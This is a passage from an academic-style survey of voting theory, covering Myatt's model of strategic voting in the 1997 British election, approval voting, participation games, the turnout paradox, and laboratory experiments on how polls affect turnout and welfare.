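The New York race is a single election, and one can choose the amount of evidence in the model to fit it. Myatt therefore also applies the model to Britain's 1997 general election, when many Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters wanted to remove the Conservatives. In 270 English constituencies, the Conservatives got between a third and a half of the votes for the three main parties, so they could be defeated only if enough of the other voters backed the same candidate.

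None of the constituencies resembled either known-distribution equilibrium, in which the third party gets almost no votes or ties exactly for second place. For his main case, Myatt assumes that a fifth of the variation in individual preferences comes from differences between local communities. People who talk mostly to neighbours then cannot learn more than they would from five independent opinions, however many conversations they have. He removes the estimated strategic votes from each result to see who would have won without them.

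| Share of variation between communities | Seats strategic voting cost the Conservatives | Well-informed supporters of the trailing challenger who switched |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | 35.8% |
| 10% | 62 | 31.9% |
| 20% | 47 | 26.3% |
| 30% | 24 | 21.9% |
| 50% | 18 | 14.6% |

At 20 per cent, the Conservatives would have won 174 of these seats instead of 127. The 26 per cent who switched is close to the political scientist Stephen Fisher's independent estimate, from survey data, that 24.4 per cent of third-placed parties' supporters with a reason to vote strategically did so. In the survey, about half of those whose preferred party came third had expected it to come second, which is as much confusion as the model requires.

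The match is encouraging, but it is to only one number, and the model can produce anything from 15 to 36 per cent within the range Myatt considers. Fisher's estimate covers all English constituencies, not just these 270. Myatt also assumes that everyone who voted Labour or Liberal Democrat ranked the Conservatives last, though he acknowledges that a significant proportion of Liberal Democrats ranked Labour last. He presents the seat totals as indicative only.

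In Myatt's model, the incentive to switch depends only on the relative chances of the two ties. If two constituencies have the same gap between the challengers, the incentive is greater where the disliked candidate has the larger lead, because more coordination is needed to beat him. This prediction is a stronger test of the model because many people expect strategic voting to be most common in close races, where a single vote is more likely to matter. Fisher found the predicted pattern across the British elections of 1987, 1992 and 1997, though the effect was weak and significant only at the 10 per cent level.

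### Polls and shared knowledge

One objection to Myatt's model is that voters learn from polls as well as from their friends, and they know that other people read the polls too. A published poll can therefore restore much of the common knowledge that Myatt removed.

Myatt adds a noisy public signal of η that every voter sees. If it shows Ottinger ahead, every liberal has a reason to favour him beyond her private evidence, and knowing that the others have the same reason strengthens her own. This time the feedback is positive. If the public signal is imprecise compared with the private ones, the shift towards Ottinger is limited. As the public signal's precision rises towards a threshold well short of perfection, the shift grows without bound. Beyond that threshold, voters who keep adjusting to one another all end up backing the publicly favoured challenger, who may be the less popular one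 if the signal is wrong.

With the New York figures and private evidence equivalent to 25 opinions, Myatt's condition fails once the public signal is as informative as a poll of about nine liberals who name only their favourite. The nine shared opinions outweigh the 25 private ones because everyone responds to them in the same direction.

An ordinary published poll would be far more informative than that. Myatt's account therefore suits British constituencies better than a statewide race. In 1997, pollsters carried out only 29 constituency polls, in 26 of the 659 constituencies. He also suggests treating a poll as private evidence if voters notice or remember it imperfectly. This may be reasonable for a brief report on an inside page, but less so for a lead that every newspaper repeats. If New York's liberals shared a clear view of who was ahead, Goodell's 1.4 million votes need another explanation,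 such as that his voters wanted to express support for him whatever the result.

Experiments suggest that voters need a shared cue to unite behind one candidate, even when they know everyone's preferences. Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, created electorates much like New York's, with a majority split between two similar candidates and a large minority behind a third. Polls before the vote significantly reduced how often the third candidate won. The winner was usually whichever majority candidate came first on the poll and the ballot. Groups that voted together repeatedly also learned to coordinate from past results.

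### Letting voters approve of both

A majority can also avoid the problem by changing the voting rule. Under approval voting, each voter may vote for as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most votes wins. A liberal voter could then vote for both Ottinger and Goodell. If all liberal voters did, Buckley would lose, but the votes would not show which of the two candidates they preferred.

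*Divided Majority and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer, 2013) studies this trade-off when the majority has common values. Its members agree that A and B are both better than C, but have only private signals about which of the two is better. They therefore want to pool their evidence as well as defeat C.

Suppose there are five majority voters and three others who always vote for C. A and B are equally likely to be the better option, and each majority voter gets a signal about which is better that is correct 70 per cent of the time. A majority voter's payoff is 1 if the better option wins, 0.5 if the other wins and 0 if C wins. Under plurality rule, it is an equilibrium for all five to follow their signals. They often split three to two, which leaves C tied for first place, and C wins 22 per cent of the time. Their average payoff is 0.73. It is also an equilibrium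 for all five to ignore their signals and vote for A. C then never wins, and their average payoff is 0.75.

Under approval voting, two of the five can approve both A and B while the other three follow their signals. The option favoured by at least two of those three signals gets at least four votes, so C cannot win. The majority picks the better option 78 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 0.89. No voter gains by changing her vote. If one of the two who approve both followed her signal instead, she would risk a three-way tie with C, and if one of the other three approved both, the useful evidence in her signal would go unused.

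Bouton and colleagues prove that approval voting can always give the majority strictly higher welfare than plurality rule in this setting, and their laboratory experiments support this. Under plurality rule, groups followed their signals when the minority was small, but when it was large, all of them united behind one option instead of pooling their evidence. Under approval voting, many participants always approved both majority options and many others always approved only the one their signal favoured, much like the five voters in the example. Participants overall approved both less often than the symmetric equilibrium predicts, but their payoffs were very close to what someone who could see all the signals would have achieved.

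This advantage may not carry over to New York. The participants disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, whereas more facts would presumably not have changed many liberals' preference for Ottinger or Goodell. In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1996) gave participants private values. Plurality rule usually produced two-candidate contests, while approval voting often produced close three-way races. The Condorcet loser won occasionally under both rules.

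A more familiar remedy, a runoff between the top two candidates, would have let the liberals vote for their favourites first and then unite against Buckley. Bouton, Gallego and colleagues compared runoffs with plurality rule in the laboratory and found no significant difference in who won or in welfare. Participants coordinated in the first round of the runoff too, even when they had little reason to, and the second rounds that still took place added a cost.

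## Deciding whether to vote when voting is costly

The models of the New York election assumed that liberals would vote and only had to choose between Ottinger and Goodell. But voting takes time and effort, and many people stay at home. When people can abstain, a voter has to predict who else will turn out, and she votes only if her vote is worth more to her than the time and effort it takes.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983), in *A strategic calculus of voting*, modelled the decision whether to vote as a participation game. Voters belong to two camps that favour different candidates, and all decide at the same time whether to vote for their favourite or abstain. A voter gets 1 if her favourite wins and 0 otherwise, and incurs a cost *c* if she votes. The candidate with more votes wins, and in the version used here a coin toss settles a tie, even if nobody has voted. A vote can turn a defeat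 into a tie or a tie into a win, and either change is worth 0.5 to the voter on average, so nobody votes if *c* is above 0.5.

### Two voters

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only voters and voting costs 0.3. If they know that they are opponents, Ana's vote is worth 0.5 whatever Ben does, because it creates a tie if he votes and breaks one if he abstains. The same is true for Ben, so both vote. Their votes cancel out, and a coin toss decides the election, as it would have if both had abstained.

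If they know that they are allies, Ana's vote matters only if Ben abstains. There is an equilibrium in which each votes with the same probability *q*, which must leave both indifferent between voting and abstaining:

$$0.5(1-q)=0.3,\qquad\text{so } q=0.4.$$

Now suppose each knows only that the other agrees with probability one half. Ana's vote is worth 0.5 if Ben is an opponent and 0.5(1 − *q*) if he is an ally, so

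$$\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12\,(0.5)(1-q)=0.3,\qquad\text{so } q=0.8.$$

The table adds up both voters' payoffs.

| What they know | True relationship | Chance that each votes | Total payoff before costs | Expected costs | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each other's preferences | Opponents | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Each other's preferences | Allies | 0.4 | 1.64 | 0.24 | 1.40 |
| Only the odds | Opponents | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
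| Only the odds | Allies | 0.8 | 1.96 | 0.48 | 1.48 |

The two voters are equally likely to be opponents or allies, so expected welfare is 0.9 when they know each other's preferences and 1.0 when they don't. Not knowing helps both opponents and allies. Opponents vote less often because each might be facing an ally, and this saves 0.12 in costs. Allies who recognise each other free-ride, each hoping that the other will vote, and 18 per cent of the time neither votes and the coin picks the candidate they both dislike. When allies are unsure, that happens only 2 per cent of the time, and the improvement is worth more than the extra cost of voting.

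When voting costs 0.25 or less, total expected welfare is the same whether preferences are private or known. Between 0.25 and 0.5, it stays at 1.0 if preferences are private but keeps falling as the cost rises if they are known. Even 1.0 is no more than Ana and Ben would get by never voting and always tossing a coin.

The comparison also depends on which equilibrium the voters play. If known allies can coordinate so that only one of them votes, their welfare is 1.7, and the average with known preferences rises to 1.05. But when preferences are private, there is also an equilibrium with expected welfare of 1.2, in which Ana always votes and Ben never does. Expected welfare is therefore still higher with private preferences if the voters can coordinate in both cases, but not if only known allies can. The same trade-off arises when a large electorate learns from a poll how opinion is split.

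### High turnout when the numbers are known

Applied to a mass election, this reasoning leads to the turnout paradox. Meir and Ghalme (2026), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, trace it to Anthony Downs, who argued in 1957 that a vote in a large electorate is so unlikely to be pivotal that its expected benefit rarely covers its cost. Yet millions of people vote. Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed in 1968 that people also value voting for its own sake, for example as a civic duty. In their account, a citizen votes if

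$$pV+D\ge G,$$

where *p* is the chance of being pivotal, *V* the benefit if her candidate wins, *D* the value of doing her duty and *G* the cost. If *p* is almost zero, only people whose sense of duty outweighs the cost turn out.

Palfrey and Rosenthal disputed the premise that *p* must be tiny, because *p* depends on how many other people vote and so has to be worked out together with turnout. If everyone else stayed at home, a single vote would decide the election. Under complete information, a vote can also have a good chance of being decisive when nearly everyone turns out.

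*Robust Rational Turnout* (Kalandrakis 2006) gives an example from a textbook exercise by Osborne. Suppose 600 people support A, 400 support B, and voting costs 0.3. Exactly 400 of A's supporters vote, and the other 200 abstain. Each B supporter votes with probability 0.9987. B can at best tie, and only if all 400 of its supporters vote, so a B supporter is pivotal when the other 399 vote. This happens with probability 0.6, which makes her vote worth exactly its cost. The A supporters who vote strictly prefer to do so, because B always either ties or finishes close behind. An extra vote from one of the 200 who abstain would matter only in a tie, which isn't likely enough to justify the cost.

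Turnout is about 80 per cent in this equilibrium, but voters gain little from it. A wins 70 per cent of the time, and the payoffs sum to about 540 before voting costs and 300 after them, compared with 500 from a coin toss with no voting.

The same game can also have equilibria that favour the other side. With three supporters of A, two of B and the same cost, the pattern just described is that two A supporters vote, one abstains, and each B supporter votes with probability 0.6, so A wins 82 per cent of the time. In another equilibrium, both B supporters always vote and each A supporter votes with probability 0.37, so B wins 82 per cent of the time. Complete information about preferences and costs is therefore not enough to predict whether the majority will win.

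Palfrey and Rosenthal found that majorities have more reason to free-ride, so they vote at lower rates than minorities. As a result, an election can be close even when most people prefer one candidate. They also found that, when ties are settled in favour of the status quo, large electorates have equilibria in which total turnout is about twice the size of the minority, even when the cost of voting is nearly 37 per cent of the benefit.

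Nöldeke and Peña (2016), in *The symmetric equilibria of symmetric voter participation games with complete information*, completed the analysis for two camps of equal size in which everyone votes with the same probability *x*. They proved a pattern that Palfrey and Rosenthal had conjectured from numerical calculations. The chance of being pivotal is 1 when *x* is 0 or 1, and lowest when *x* is one half. It is also symmetric, because an even split among a few voters is as likely as an even split among equally few abstainers. If the cost is below a threshold, nobody randomises, and the only equilibrium of this kind is for everyone to vote. Above the threshold and below 0.5, there are two more, one with low turnout and one with high turnout, and their voting probabilities add up to 1. With *s* people in each camp, the threshold is

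$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{2s-1}\binom{2s-1}{s},$$

which is 0.20 for camps of eight and about 0.025 for camps of 500.

With 500 people in each camp and a voting cost of 0.3, the expected number of voters is about 1.4 in the low-turnout equilibrium, and the expected number of abstainers is about 1.4 in the high-turnout equilibrium. In that equilibrium, raising the cost to 0.4 reduces the expected number of abstainers to about 0.5, so turnout rises with cost. People accept a higher cost only if they are more likely to be pivotal, which requires fewer abstentions when almost everyone votes. Since one camp's gain is the other's loss, payoffs before costs always sum to 500. At a cost of 0.3, total payoffs after costs are about 200 with high turnout and just under 500 with low turnout.

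### Private costs in a growing electorate

These high-turnout equilibria depend on voters predicting the number of votes on each side almost exactly. In *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1985) made voters uncertain about each other's preferences and costs. They found that in a large electorate, only people with negligible or negative net costs vote. A person with a negative net cost would rather vote than not, even with no chance of changing the result.

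To see why, suppose each of *n* voters is equally likely to support either candidate, and draws a private cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A voter turns out if her cost is below some cutoff *x*, so the expected number of votes is *nx*. The gap between the candidates then has a standard deviation of √(*nx*), and a vote is worth about 1/√(2π*nx*). A voter whose cost is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, which gives

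$$x\approx(2\pi n)^{-1/3}.$$

Turnout is about 5.4 per cent in an electorate of a thousand and 0.54 per cent in an electorate of a million. In the larger electorate, nobody votes if their cost of voting is more than about half a per cent of the prize. Turnout tends to zero as the electorate grows, but it would tend to 10 per cent if a tenth of the electorate enjoyed voting.

Kalandrakis considers it common but imprecise to read the two results together as showing that high turnout is possible under complete information and impossible under incomplete information.

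### Shrinking the uncertainty instead

Kalandrakis's argument builds on a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1973, which gives randomised voting a natural interpretation. Suppose the two known allies who each voted with probability 0.4 now have private costs, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0.29 and 0.31. Each votes if her own cost is below about 0.298. Her cost determines whether she votes, but the other doesn't know that cost and so expects her to vote with a probability of about 0.4. Harsanyi showed that any "regular" equilibrium of a complete-information game has close counterparts like this one when players have a little private information.

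An equilibrium is regular if everyone who votes or abstains for certain strictly prefers to do so, and if the equations that make the other voters indifferent have a solution that shifts only slightly when payoffs change slightly. Harsanyi proved that almost all games have only regular equilibria, but participation games, in which every voter has the same cost and the size of the victory is irrelevant, are such a restricted family that they could easily all be exceptions. Kalandrakis proved, contrary to his own expectation, that for any given electorate, every equilibrium is regular at all but a finite number of costs. The high-turnout equilibria therefore survive if voters are slightly unsure about one another's costs, preferred candidates, or both.

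Kalandrakis's result doesn't contradict Palfrey and Rosenthal's, because they take limits in a different order. Palfrey and Rosenthal fix the distribution of private costs and enlarge the electorate, whereas Kalandrakis fixes the electorate, however large, and shrinks the uncertainty.

A small change to the example with equal camps shows both effects. Suppose everyone's cost is 0.3, except that each person independently has a small chance of a cost so high that she won't vote. The table gives the value of a vote if everyone else whose cost is 0.3 votes.

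| Voters | Chance of a prohibitive cost | Expected number kept away | Value of a vote | Worth a cost of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.34 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.12 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.34 | Yes |

In the first three rows, the chance of a prohibitive cost stays the same while the electorate grows, and near-universal turnout soon stops being an equilibrium. In the last row, the electorate is still a million but that chance is smaller, and near-universal turnout is an equilibrium again. Whether it is an equilibrium depends on how many people are likely to stay away unexpectedly. At a cost of 0.3, that number must average no more than about 1.4.

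Such precision is hard to believe in a national election. Kalandrakis accepts that a tight cluster of costs around one value may be implausible in a large population, and suggests that different social groups could each have their own narrow range. Almost everyone in the low-cost groups would vote, and only people in the higher-cost groups would be hard to predict. Costs could then vary widely across the population, but voters would still have to predict the total on each side very closely. Kalandrakis has shown that incomplete information alone does not rule out high turnout. Palfrey and Rosenthal's order of limits is still the better guide to real electorates, because voters don't usually become more predictable as their number grows.

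### A random number of voters

Even the number of voters may be unknown. Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, developed a class of games in which the number of players follows a Poisson distribution, and used a large voting game as an example. If the expected number of players is a million, the standard deviation is a thousand.

The Poisson assumption greatly simplifies the calculations. The numbers of people who vote for A, vote for B and abstain are independent of one another, so learning that A has many votes doesn't change what one should believe about B's total. A voter also has the same beliefs about the number of *other* people in the game as an outside observer has about the total number. Her own presence is evidence that the electorate is large, which exactly offsets leaving herself out of the count.

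If each camp has an expected size of 500 instead of exactly 500 members, and voting still costs 0.3, the low-turnout equilibrium remains, with an expected 1.4 votes in total, but the high-turnout one disappears. The high-turnout equilibrium required voters to know the exact size of each camp, so that the number of votes was predictable when only a few people abstained. With uncertain sizes, the gap between the candidates has a standard deviation of about 32 votes even if everybody votes, so a vote is worth only 0.013, far less than it costs. Kalandrakis notes that Myerson's example also has a unique equilibrium with low turnout in a large electorate.

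Turnout also adjusts to the size of the camps. If the expected sizes are 600 and 400, members of both camps are willing to vote at a cost of 0.3 only if the two candidates have the same expected number of votes. People in the smaller camp therefore vote 1.5 times as often as those in the larger one, and each side wins half the time. Welfare is almost exactly what a coin toss would give.

### An unknown split of opinion

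In a Poisson model, the number of voters is uncertain, but voters still know how opinion is divided on average. Myatt (2015), in *A Theory of Voter Turnout*, argues that the important uncertainty is about this average division. If each voter supports a candidate with a known probability other than one half and everyone votes, the chance of a tie shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows. With aggregate uncertainty about that probability, the chance shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of voters, as in the earlier example where doubt about *p* raised the chance of a tie to 1 in 80,000.

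In Myatt's model, a fraction *p* of voters prefer the leading candidate. Nobody knows *p*, but everyone starts from the same beliefs about it, with mean *p̄* and density *f*, and then takes their own preference into account. Let *u* be the benefit of seeing one's favourite win, *c* the cost of voting and *n* the number of eligible voters. When some people in each camp abstain, the expected turnout rate is approximately

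$$\frac{2\bar p(1-\bar p)f(\bar p)}{n}\times\frac{u}{c}.$$

Myatt applies this to a city of 100,000 people, of whom 75,000 can vote. A poll suggests, with 95 per cent confidence, that between 57 and 62 per cent of these voters prefer the leader. Each is willing to vote if the chance of changing the result is at least 1 in 2,500. With *p̄* at 0.6, predicted turnout is about 50 per cent.

Turnout is higher among the underdog's supporters, however. About 63 per cent of them vote, compared with only 42 per cent of the leader's supporters, so each candidate can expect the votes of a quarter of the electorate. This happens because voters treat their own preference as evidence of how popular the candidates are. The underdog's supporters think the underdog is a little more popular than the leader's supporters do. When the leader's advantage in numbers exceeds any advantage the underdog has in turnout,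 the underdog's supporters therefore consider a tie more likely than the leader's supporters do. More of them then vote, until the leader's net advantage disappears.

The leader then wins only if her true support is above the expected 60 per cent. If it is 59 per cent, she probably loses, although a clear majority prefers her. If everyone cares equally about the result, an election like this picks the wrong candidate about half the time. Myatt finds that the bias is only partial when costs vary from voter to voter. How strongly voters care also affects the result, as it did with bonus votes. If the leader's supporters cared twice as much as the underdog's, she would need true support of only 43 per cent.

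The weak point of the calculation is the 1-in-2,500 chance, which implies that the result is worth 2,500 times the cost of voting. In the game with a prize of 1 and a cost of 0.3, the ratio is only 3.3, and the same formula gives about 50 votes in the whole city. Aggregate uncertainty doesn't produce high turnout unless each voter values the result at many times the cost of voting, and this ratio must be higher in a larger electorate.

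Myatt answers that voters may care slightly about other people. Suppose a voter thinks her candidate would make every citizen $250 a year better off for five years, and she values a dollar for someone else at a hundredth of a cent. In a population of five million, a win is worth $625,000 to her. If voting costs $5, she will vote when her chance of deciding the result is at least 1 in 125,000, which is enough for turnout of about 50 per cent. Doubling the population halves her chance of deciding the result but doubles the value of winning, so turnout does not fall. Evren, in *Altruism and Voting* (2012), also obtains significant turnout in arbitrarily large electorates by assuming that some voters are altruistic but nobody knows what fraction of each candidate's supporters are.

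*A Rational Choice Theory of Voter Turnout* (Myatt 2012), which presents an earlier version of the argument, cites Guillermo Owen and Bernard Grofman, who thought that a voter with a 1-in-21,000 chance of affecting an election would do best to stay at home. That is right for a voter who thinks only of her own income, but not obviously right for one who believes that the result matters to millions of people.

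Aggregate uncertainty doesn't always raise turnout, either. Suppose everyone knew that each voter preferred the leader with probability 0.6, and all voters had the same cost. Turnout in the two camps could again adjust until their expected votes were equal, and the chance of a tie would then fall only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of votes. At stakes of 2,500 to one, voting would remain worthwhile until about a million people had voted, provided the electorate was large enough. Myatt's model produces about 37,500 votes with the same stakes and the same poll. But the million-vote equilibrium requires voters to know the split of opinion to within roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which is more precise than any poll can be, while Myatt's model assumes they know only what a real electorate might know.

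### Voters who misjudge their chances

In all these models, voters correctly calculate their chance of being pivotal from what they know. Meir and Ghalme keep the assumption that people vote when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, but let them estimate this chance by a rule of thumb. The estimate can depend on the expected number of votes and the expected margin, and it never rises when either increases.

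Turnout in a large electorate depends on how likely voters think their vote is to be decisive when they expect a tie. If this estimate tends to zero as the electorate grows, as the true probability does, the only equilibrium in the limit is one in which only people with no net cost vote. The candidate with more of these supporters wins, even if most people prefer the other. If the estimate instead stays above some positive level however large the electorate, there can also be equilibria with substantial turnout. Whether these elections are close depends on the estimate when one candidate is clearly ahead. If that estimate tends to zero as the electorate grows, the elections must be nearly tied, because voters would drop out if the margin were clear.

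In one of Meir and Ghalme's examples, 60 per cent of the population support A. A sixth of these supporters always vote, and the rest have voting costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Voters estimate their chance of being pivotal as 1 divided by the product of the expected margin and the square root of the number of votes. In a large electorate, there is a stable equilibrium in which everyone with a cost below about 0.6 votes. Turnout is about 80 per cent, split almost equally between the candidates. A's expected lead is about 1.7 standard deviations, so A wins 95 per cent of the time, and a larger electorate does not raise this probability. As the electorate grew, A's chance of winning would approach 100 per cent if the estimate responded less strongly to the margin, and 50 per cent if it responded more strongly.

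People might easily overestimate the chance of a tie. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Ghalme and Meir, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, mentions voters who judge the race from a small sample of other people. Someone who treats 24 evenly divided acquaintances as the whole electorate would put the chance of a tie at 16 per cent. In an evenly divided electorate of a million in which everyone votes, the true figure is about 0.08 per cent. If the sample stays the same size as the electorate grows, the estimate doesn't tend to zero, so turnout can be substantial even when one candidate is clearly ahead.

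Some evidence supports this approach. Meir and Ghalme cite a large field experiment by Alan Gerber and colleagues, in which people greatly overestimated the chance of a close result. They also cite laboratory work by David Levine and Palfrey, in which people abstained more often when the electorate was larger or the margin wider. Overestimating the chance of a close result could therefore explain part of the turnout that a correct calculation does not.

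In a different laboratory experiment, Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2016), in *What makes voters turn out*, found that people were more likely to vote the larger the advantage they expected for their own side. This result is harder to reconcile with any of these models. Myatt's model predicts higher turnout among the underdog's supporters, and Meir and Ghalme's rules of thumb give both candidates' supporters the same estimate of their chances, so neither explains why people would vote more when they expect their side to win.

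## Publishing a poll before a costly vote

People can learn from a poll which side is larger before they decide whether to vote. If everyone sees the poll and believes it, the electorate moves closer to complete information. In the model Taylor and Yildirim (2010) present in *Public information and electoral bias*, voters who know how opinion is split turn out in greater numbers and produce closer elections, but they are worse off on average even though they are better informed.

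### Why a known majority can lose half the time

Suppose each of *n* voters prefers A with probability *p* > ½ and otherwise prefers B. Everyone knows *p*. All voters gain the same amount if their side wins and have the same cost of voting. A's supporters all vote with the same probability, *x*ₐ, and B's supporters all vote with probability *x*ᵦ. Each voter therefore expects any other voter to vote for A with probability *a* = *px*ₐ and for B with probability *b* = (1 − *p*)*x*ᵦ.

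A vote matters if the others are tied or if the voter's own side is one vote behind. A tie is equally likely from both camps' point of view. For A to be one behind, some number *k* of the others must vote for A and *k* + 1 for B. Swapping the two totals gives a case in which B is one behind, and the two probabilities differ by a single factor:

$$\frac{\Pr(A\text{ is one behind})}{\Pr(B\text{ is one behind})}=\frac{b}{a}.$$

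If A is expected to get more votes, a vote for B is therefore more likely to matter. But when some people in each camp vote and others abstain, a vote must be worth exactly its cost in both camps, so it must be equally likely to matter in both. This requires *a* = *b*. If two thirds of voters prefer A, B's supporters must vote twice as often as A's. Both sides then have the same chance of reaching any given total, so each wins half the time, which is Taylor and Yildirim's neutrality result.

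Now suppose voters know that two thirds of them support one option, but think that option is equally likely to be A or B. Neither camp knows whether it is the larger one, so both vote at the same rate, and the more popular option gets twice as many votes on average. Taylor and Yildirim find that when voters don't know the distribution of preferences, the majority is more likely to win, expected turnout is lower and welfare is higher.

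Goeree and Großer (2004), in *False Consensus Voting and Welfare Reducing Polls*, explain why turnout is lower without a poll. In their model, people treat their own preference as a draw from the population, and so as evidence of what others want. A voter who prefers A gives A a two-thirds chance of being the more popular option. The chance that another voter agrees with her is then (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 5/9. She has less reason to vote than she would in an evenly divided electorate because others are more likely to vote her way. A poll removes this effect. Once members of the smaller camp vote twice as often as members of the larger one, the next vote is equally likely to go either way, and total turnout rises to the level of an evenly divided electorate.

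Agranov and colleagues calculate the effects of a poll for nine voters, a prize of $2 each and a voting cost of 50 cents. Without a poll, each person votes with probability 0.21, which gives the more popular option a 67 per cent chance of winning. With a poll, the probability is 0.19 in the larger camp and 0.39 in the smaller one, and each side wins half the time. The group's expected welfare falls from $9.95 to $8.99. About three quarters of the loss comes from fewer people getting the result they want, and the rest from higher voting costs.

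Neutrality depends on people in both camps being indifferent between voting and abstaining. This condition fails when voting costs 25 cents, because everyone in the smaller camp then votes after a poll, while 70 per cent of the larger camp does. The more popular option wins about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent without a poll.

The result also requires everyone in a camp to behave alike. Otherwise, complete information allows lopsided equilibria like the earlier one in which only 400 of A's 600 supporters vote. It also requires equal voting costs. Suppose instead that each person's cost comes from the same continuous range. If both sides expected the same number of votes, a vote would be equally likely to matter in both camps, so people in both would vote at the same rate and the larger camp would get more votes. So when costs vary, the smaller camp's higher turnout rate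 narrows the gap in votes but doesn't close it.

### Announcing the odds or the head count

In the models above, a poll reveals the probability that a voter prefers A. In two of the main experiments, voters instead learn the exact size of each camp, which turns the election into the participation game with complete information.

Großer and Schram (2008), in *Public Opinion Polls, Voter Turnout, and Welfare*, divided 288 students into 24 electorates of twelve, almost all of which voted 100 times. Each electorate had two camps of three to nine members. Each student received 4 tokens if her camp won and 1 if it lost, and paid 1 to vote. Half the electorates learned the size of both camps before every vote, and the other half never did.

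In *The welfare effects of public opinion polls*, Klor and Winter (2006) placed 84 students in electorates of seven, with a prize of 10 tokens and a voting cost of 4. Each student voted twice in each of 20 rounds, first knowing only her own preference and then knowing how many people were in each camp. The same students faced both conditions, but always in the same order.

Agranov and colleagues ran 440 elections with 198 participants in groups of nine. A coin toss chose a red or a blue jar, and each participant had a two-thirds chance of preferring the jar's colour. In some groups, participants knew only their own preferences. In others, a "perfect poll" revealed the jar but not how many members preferred each colour. In a third set, participants said how they intended to vote and saw the totals before voting.

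The neutrality result is only approximate when the head count is exact. In Klor and Winter's equilibrium, the smaller camp wins 51 per cent of the time when the split is four to three and 56 per cent when it is five to two. Each person's decision to vote depends on how likely the other members of her camp are to vote in her place. When turnout is low, the expected number of votes from those other members is roughly equal across the two camps in equilibrium. A camp's total also includes her own expected vote, which is larger in the smaller camp because its members vote more often.

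### The larger camp turned out more

The table compares predictions with behaviour in Agranov and colleagues' experiment. Where participants could tell which camp was likely to be larger, the table lists that camp's turnout first. Welfare is the group's total payoff after voting costs.

| Voting cost | What participants learned | Predicted turnout | Observed turnout | Predicted welfare | Observed welfare |
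|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | Own preference only | 61% | 55% | $10.71 | $10.37 |
| 25 cents | The jar | 70% and 100% | 63% and 38% | $10.12 | $10.91 |
| 25 cents | Participants' intentions | – | 58% and 40% | – | $11.10 |
| 50 cents | Own preference only | 21% | 43% | $9.95 | $9.63 |
| 50 cents | The jar | 19% and 39% | 52% and 27% | $8.99 | $9.98 |
| 50 cents | Participants' intentions | – | 50% and 31% | – | $9.29 |

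The model predicts that the smaller camp will vote at a higher rate than the larger camp after a poll, but in the experiment the larger camp voted at the higher rate at both costs. Knowing the jar made the larger camp vote more often and the smaller camp less often. At a cost of 25 cents, the option most of the group preferred won 80 per cent of elections without a poll, 90 per cent when participants knew the jar and 93 per cent when they saw one another's intentions. At 50 cents, the figures were 80, 85 and 84 per cent. Total voting costs hardly changed, and none of the differences in welfare were statistically significant. The experiment therefore contradicts the prediction that polls do harm, but it doesn't establish that they help.

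Klor and Winter's results varied more with the split. In groups divided four to three, revealing the split raised turnout from just under 25 per cent to 40 per cent, and turnout was then more than a fifth higher in the larger camp than in the smaller one. The larger camp won 71 per cent of elections when the split was revealed, compared with 54 per cent when nobody knew it. In more lopsided groups, the two camps' turnout did not differ significantly. The next table gives welfare as a percentage of the highest possible total, which is reached when one member of the larger camp votes and nobody else does.

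| Split | Predicted wins for larger camp, split unknown | Predicted wins for larger camp, split known | Observed welfare, split unknown | Observed welfare, split known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 53% | 49% | 78% | 72% |
| 5 to 2 | 60% | 44% | 75% | 80% |
| 6 to 1 | 66% | 45% | 76% | 86% |

Information lowered welfare in the closest elections even though the larger camp won more of them. In a group split four to three, a win for the larger camp pleases only one more person than a win for the smaller one, so it adds only 10 tokens. The extra wins were worth about 1.7 tokens per election, while the extra turnout cost about 4. In a group split six to one, a win for the larger camp adds 50 tokens. Only the fall in welfare at four to three is clearly significant, and the rise at six to one is not significant.

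Großer and Schram found a similar pattern. Overall, polls raised turnout by 22 to 28 per cent. When the poll revealed an even split of six to six, turnout was 49 per cent in electorates where anyone's preference could change between votes, compared with about 30 per cent in similar electorates without polls. When the camps are equal in size, the group's total payoff from the result is the same whichever side wins, so the extra votes cost the group about 2 tokens with no benefit. In the published version, Großer and Schram (2010) report that when polls revealed a less even split, turnout fell but welfare did not.

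In every uneven split, informed members of the larger camp voted at a higher rate than those of the smaller one. Polls significantly increased the larger camp's wins only when the split was seven to five. In half the electorates, six of the twelve members kept the same preference throughout, while the other six could change sides between votes. Polls raised turnout only among those who could change sides. Members with fixed preferences voted about 40 per cent of the time with or without a poll.

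Agranov and colleagues found that when voters themselves were polled, few lied about which option they favoured. In theory they have a reason to lie, because a red supporter who claims to support blue makes blue's supporters think they are safely ahead, and some of them stay at home. Yet of those who said they would vote, only 6 per cent went on to vote for a different option from the one they had named. People who named their true favourite also earned more on average, at $1.15 per election compared with $0.98 for those who named the other option. People were much less reliable about whether they would vote at all. In the poll 82 per cent said they would, but fewer than half did.

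### Why members of a majority vote

In *On Public Opinion Polls and Voters' Turnout*, Klor and Winter (2014) attribute the higher turnout in slight majorities to mistaken beliefs about how likely a vote is to be pivotal. They asked the same students to estimate this probability for each size of camp. The students gave higher estimates for the larger camp, and when the split was four to three, those who gave higher estimates were more likely to vote.

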